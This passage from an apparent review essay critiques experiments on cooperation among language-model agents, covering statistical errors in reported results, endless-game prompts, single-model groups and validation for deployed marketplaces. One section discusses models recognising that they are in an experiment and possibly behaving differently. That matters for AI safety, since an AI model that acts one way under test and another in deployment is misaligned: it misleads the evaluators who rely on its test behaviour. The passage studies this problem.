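where 0.2055 is the variance of the five values. The reported 0.24 is therefore too large. Two other results have the same problem: Gemini at γ = 0.1 (0.50 ± 0.25, where the maximum is 0.22) and DeepSeek Chat with self-reports (0.73 ± 0.22, where it is 0.19). All three figures would be possible with four runs, so a missing run is one explanation, and a mistake in the calculation is another. This does not change the direction of any result, but it is a reason to rely on the individual runs where they are available.

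### Endless games that stop

ALIGN's open-ended prompt describes an endless game in which no pair meets twice, which is impossible with nine agents. The prompt does not give the size of the group, but the log contains names. An agent that has met seven others and sees only one agent in a long log that it has not met could work out that its next encounter may be its last. If it is the donor in that encounter, it should refuse to donate.

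DeepSeek Reasoner always helped, even in these last encounters, so it evidently accepted the description of the game as endless. This description is useful for testing whether a model can reason about an endless game, but deployed agents may learn from experience how long their interactions usually last.

An honest alternative is to end the game at random, with γ as the probability of another encounter. At γ = 0.99, the group would need more than 100 members and thousands of encounters. At γ = 0.9, cooperation would still be worthwhile in theory, each agent would have ten encounters on average, and a group of 50 would run out of new partners less than 1 per cent of the time.

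### Models that know the game

Language models' training data includes text about the prisoner's dilemma and the conditions under which people cooperate in it, so the models may repeat a textbook conclusion instead of working out what their own situation requires. ALIGN's prompts make the game easy to recognise because they name both the game and the relevant theory.

The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined how common this problem is in 576 studies of LLM societies. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were given the studies' instructions and correctly identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. A study passed the test if fewer than half of the models identified its purpose, and only 29.2 per cent of the studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust passed. An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8 per cent, but it covered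 only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

A model may recognise an experiment without behaving differently because of it. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested whether recognition affects behaviour by repeating a study of friendship in which agents had tended towards balanced relationships, such as treating a friend's enemy as their own. In the original version, agents often cited the relevant theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer friendships from conversation instead of reading them from a list, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 61 to 34 per cent. The new task was also harder, so recognition may not account for the whole difference.

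ALIGN has some evidence that the models do more than recall textbook results. A model that recalled only that endless games support cooperation would tend to help at every discount factor, but three of the four models classed as reasoning models almost always refused at γ = 0.1. They must have taken the discount factor into account, although textbooks also teach that cooperation depends on patience. A stronger test would describe the donation game as ordinary work, with coding agents deciding whether to spend computing time on a stranger's problem, and would leave out words such as "cooperate", "defect" and "equilibrium". The researchers could ask the agents afterwards what they thought the task was for.

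The networks in *The Reciprocity Gradient* start with no textbook knowledge, but they provide little evidence about agents built on language models, which will carry what they learned in training into any marketplace. That knowledge harms an experiment mainly when the agents recognise the game in the laboratory but would not recognise the same incentives in deployment.

### Groups of copies

In the donor game, RepuNet and ALIGN experiments, all agents in a group ran on the same model. Copies of one model tend to interpret messages the same way and expect the same behaviour from others, which makes it easier for them to settle on a shared norm. The results therefore measure how well copies of the same model cooperate.

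RepuNet gives its agents different characters, but they may still vary less than people do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured behavioural variation found less of it among simulated people than in human populations. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that copies of one model may converge on its biases, and that a researcher could mistake this for social influence.

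That warning concerns simulations of human society. In a study of LLM agents, using copies of one model can be realistic, since many firms may build their agents on the same popular model. But a marketplace would probably contain several models, and their norms could clash, since models differ widely in how they judge refusals. An experiment could divide nine agents among three models and compare how often agents help copies of their own model with how often they help the others. If cooperation dropped mainly between agents built on different models, the success of single-model groups would be weak evidence that a mixed market would cooperate.

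### From games to deployed agents

Two reviews of LLM social simulations identify validation (showing that a simulation matches what it is meant to represent) as a central weakness. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) argues that language models may make validation harder because how they reach decisions is hard to inspect. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls for evidence at three levels: the individual agents, the mechanism that links them, and the group outcome. Convincing messages provide only part of the evidence needed at the level of individual agents.

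Experiments on LLM agents have one advantage over simulations of people, because the researcher can test the same model that a firm will deploy. But the test situation still differs from deployment. ALIGN's donors know exactly how much their help benefits the recipient and how much they lose by giving it. A coding agent that receives a request has to estimate both, and if it refuses, the requesting agent may not know whether it was unwilling or unable to help. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may also have several goals, unequal abilities, private channels and groups whose members change.

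Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require stronger tests of robustness. They distinguish exploratory claims, claims about mechanisms, and claims about what an intervention will do in practice. ALIGN's results across eight models and four games are good exploratory evidence that public gossip can raise cooperation. The claim that gossip works because agents read and act on individual records is about a mechanism, so it needs controls such as the empty log and the shuffled names. A recommendation that marketplaces adopt public gossip would need evidence from marketplaces.

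An operator could obtain that evidence with a randomised trial. It would have to randomise whole groups of agents, giving some groups a log and others none, because one agent's message affects everyone who reads it. If the operator split a market into 60 separate groups and gave half of them a log, it would have 30 observations per condition, however many transactions each group completed. It could measure how often agents helped and how often groups excluded agents that had done nothing wrong.

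Simulations could reduce the number of such trials. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a two-stage method in which a simulation must reproduce established findings before it is used to make new predictions. For gossip among deployed agents, the first stage could not start until at least one trial had produced a finding.
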